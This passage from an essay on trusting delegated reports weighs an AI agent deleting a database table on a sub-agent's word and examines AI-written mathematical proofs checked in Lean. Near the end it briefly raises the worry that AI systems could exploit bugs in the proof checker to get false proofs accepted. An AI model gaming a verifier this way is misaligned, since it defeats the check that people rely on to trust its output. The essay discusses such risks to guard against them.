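For Lackey, the verdict depends on what the company has asked the agent to do. If the agent's job is to delete whatever the sub-agent lists, nobody expects it to have grounds of its own. If the company has put it in charge of the database and asked it to decide which tables are safe to remove, the company can reasonably expect it to explain why this one is. The agent can do that if it has run the query, because it can say which programs it looked for and what it found. The 200 earlier reports don't give it such an explanation.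 Neither does a backup, although most people would probably be less demanding if the company could restore the table. A second sub-agent that merely replied "confirmed" wouldn't help the agent explain the decision either.

Grounds would also help the agent respond to new information, as they would help Matilda. If someone in the accounts department mentions a tax report that runs every January, the agent can't tell from the sub-agent's bare report whether the sub-agent considered the tax report.

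Under the probability view, the agent can compare its options in dollars. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that 98% of such reports are right, as the company's record suggests, and that the company can restore a deleted database table from backup for $600.

| Type of deletion | Loss if p is false | Probability needed | Value of deleting on the report alone | Most a perfect query is worth |
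|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $60,000 | 0.995 | −$906 | $294 |
| Restorable | $600 | 0.67 | $282 | $12 |

The agent should not permanently delete the table based only on the report, but it may delete it in a way that the company can reverse. In either case, it should spend the $2 on the query first. If no query were available and only one report in 500 were wrong, permanent deletion would be worth about $179 on average.

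A backup protects the company only if the company discovers the mistake before the backup expires. Suppose the backup lasts 30 days. If the agent deletes the table in June and the company next needs it for the January tax report, the backup will be gone before anyone notices. If the company discovered only half of all mistakes within 30 days, the "restorable" deletion would lose $312 on average. The company would have to discover more than three-quarters of them in time for the deletion to be worthwhile.

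### Relaying a report or vouching for it

The agent may also have to tell the company what it found. If it says "nothing uses this table", it vouches for p. If it says "the sub-agent reports that nothing uses this table", it only relays the report, and it has excellent grounds for saying so because the report is in its input. Which statement the company needs depends on what it asked for. As Benton pointed out about Derek, someone who consults an expert may want any competent opinion or that expert's own. If the company wanted the agent's own assessment, a relayed report doesn't provide one, but the company can at least tell that it is missing.

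Lackey's objection to Matilda's flat assertion doesn't apply to an agent that says only that its sub-agent reported p, because that agent has not itself asserted p.

Relaying also changes what the agent can act on. If the agent's premise is that nothing uses the table, it follows fairly directly that it should delete the table, but if its premise is only that the sub-agent reports this, it also needs a premise about how often such reports are right. It might then decide to rename the table for a while, so that any program that needs it stops with an error and the company can fix the problem in a minute. But if the agent deletes the table anyway, the company loses just as much data as it would have if the agent had taken the report as fact.

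OpenAI has both vouched for results and relayed them. In August 2026, the company published ten results on long-standing mathematical problems, each with a computer-checkable proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). AI produced the arguments, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* takes responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October, the company published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. It warned that some of the results without a computer-checked proof could contain problems, and promised to fix them quickly (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

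Three weeks later, OpenAI gave mathematicians even less evidence to assess. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, others can report OpenAI's claim but have little basis for vouching for the result.

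A relayed report is useful only if later agents keep the attribution. If one agent passes on "the sub-agent reports that p" and the next shortens it to "p", the company will mistake an unchecked report for a finding. If two agents relay the same report without naming its source, the company may think two sources agree.

### Reasons, a track record or a check

An agent that doesn't want to rely on a bare report can ask the source for reasons. Suppose the sub-agent explains that no program has read the table in the last 90 days. The agent can then see a gap in the reasoning, because a program that runs every January would not show up in a 90-day log in June. But a model can invent a reason as easily as a conclusion, so the agent benefits mainly from reasons it can verify.

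The agent can rely on a track record without understanding anything about databases, but the record takes a long time to build up when mistakes are serious. For permanent deletion, the sub-agent's error rate has to be below 0.5%, and the company would need to see about 600 correct reports in a row to be 95% confident of that. For a deletion the company could always reverse, eight correct reports in a row would be enough.

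New AI systems seldom have such a record. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought after expert feedback that at least five were probably correct, but an attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Even if exactly five were correct, the model's success rate on similar problems could be anywhere between about 19% and 81%. We can infer very little from this about the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published eight months later.

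A record can also mislead if it leaves out failures. The October manuscripts cover 372 problems out of roughly 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues that the company should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Knowing these failures would help others judge how many false proofs to expect. Suppose the model wrote false proofs for 1% of the problems it did not really solve, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the errors. About 37 of the 372 published solutions would then be wrong.

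An independent check is often better than either reasons or a record. With the query, the agent doesn't have to trust the sub-agent. But the check has to be truly independent, because a second sub-agent that looked at the same 90-day log would miss the January report too. It also has to take much less effort than redoing the original work, or the agent would gain little by delegating. Checking a mathematical proof can meet both conditions, because a computer can verify in minutes a proof that took great effort to find.

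### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before language models could write them. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and using a computer to check them all, which was too much work for anyone to repeat by hand.

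Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof introduced a new way of knowing a theorem. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, checking that each step follows from earlier ones. Part of Appel and Haken's argument rests instead on evidence that the computer worked properly, which makes it more like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who accept whatever a genius called Simon tells them and write "Simon says" in their proofs. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

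Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt, and he applied this to computer output. A mathematician has to see the printout to read it, but on Burge's view, seeing it only gives her access to the claim. Her perception isn't part of her warrant for believing the claim, so she can know the theorem without relying on evidence from experience.

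The disagreement resembles the one between reductionists and non-reductionists about testimony. Tymoczko holds that someone who relies on a computer proof needs evidence that the computer is reliable, while Burge holds that she only needs to have no reason for doubt. Burge's view has become harder to apply. Fluent mathematical prose used to be a fairly good sign that somebody had thought the argument through, but a language model can now produce it for a false proof. An agent that accepted every report it understood would delete the table immediately.

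Tymoczko's position also has a weakness, because hardly anyone can survey the longest human proofs. In algebra, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages written by many mathematicians. Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people recognise it as a proof, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it one. If Teller is right, having a computer check each step is another way to recognise a proof.

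In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that Coq, a general-purpose proof checker, verified in full. People still couldn't survey the proof, but they now had to trust only a checker that other mathematicians had tried on many different proofs, rather than programs that Appel and Haken had written for this one problem.

### Proofs verified in Lean

Lean is a newer system of the same kind. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument, written in Lean's programming language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still produce a proof that passes, and people can rely on that proof without relying on the model.

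Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, is more cautious in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He adds that, from a sceptical standpoint, he doesn't *know* OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself. If the necessity claim is right, Friedman could not use a verified theorem as a premise in his own work until he had done the same for that theorem. That seems too strict. He is right that someone who trusts Lean hasn't seen the reasons for the theorem, but Lean is an unusual authority because anyone with a computer can rerun the check and mathematicians can study the kernel.

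The October manuscripts show why the check matters. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. In the same article, the mathematician Alex Townsend says that the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

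Errors can spread further when one result depends on others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof, included in the release, that no algorithm can decide for every equation of a certain kind whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new papers in the release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being right, the full proof would have only a 73% chance of holding up.

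### What a verified proof leaves open

Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses what mathematicians meant. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. If a formal statement accidentally includes conditions that nothing can satisfy, a model could prove it easily and Lean would accept the proof. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. Its natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 evaluates to 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning in Lean.

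Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some of these statements are much easier to check than others. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a hidden mistake.

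Other papers have Lean code that doesn't cover their main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, says that people should run certain tests before trusting code that an AI system wrote, and that in many cases nobody had systematically run them on OpenAI's release. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post says that of 290 results with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Without those 38, about 252 of the 722 papers, or 35%, have code that at least states the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed more than this, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that the company is sharing formal versions of "many of the proofs".

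Even when a formal proof is correct, the paper published with it may not explain it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, along with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the paper's conclusion but does not show that the paper's argument is sound.

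The checker may also have faults. The Xena post mentions a bug in Lean that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. It also acknowledges the worry that AI systems will exploit such bugs to get a false proof accepted. People can guard against this by running the proof through a second checker written by different programmers, since running it through Lean twice would not help.

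Verification also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The result had simplified his own work, although nobody had yet checked the proof and he wasn't sure that anybody understood it. Ana Caraiani, of Imperial College London, says in the same report that in mathematics it is essential to know why as well as what. Carter and Gordon would presumably agree that anyone who presents the result as an expert needs to know why it is true. But mathematicians can safely use a result that they can neither verify nor explain, by proving that *if* it is true, something else follows. Such a theorem still holds if OpenAI's proof fails, so using the result this way is rather like making a deletion that the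 company can reverse.

For the database, the closest thing to a verified proof is a query that the sub-agent sends back with its report. The orchestrating agent can rerun it and see that it returns no programs, regardless of the sub-agent's track record. But it still has to compare the query with what the company meant. "Nothing uses this table" might mean that no program has read it for 90 days, that no program could read it, or that nobody will ever want it. Logs can't show whether an auditor will ask for the old orders next year, so the agent would have to ask the company.
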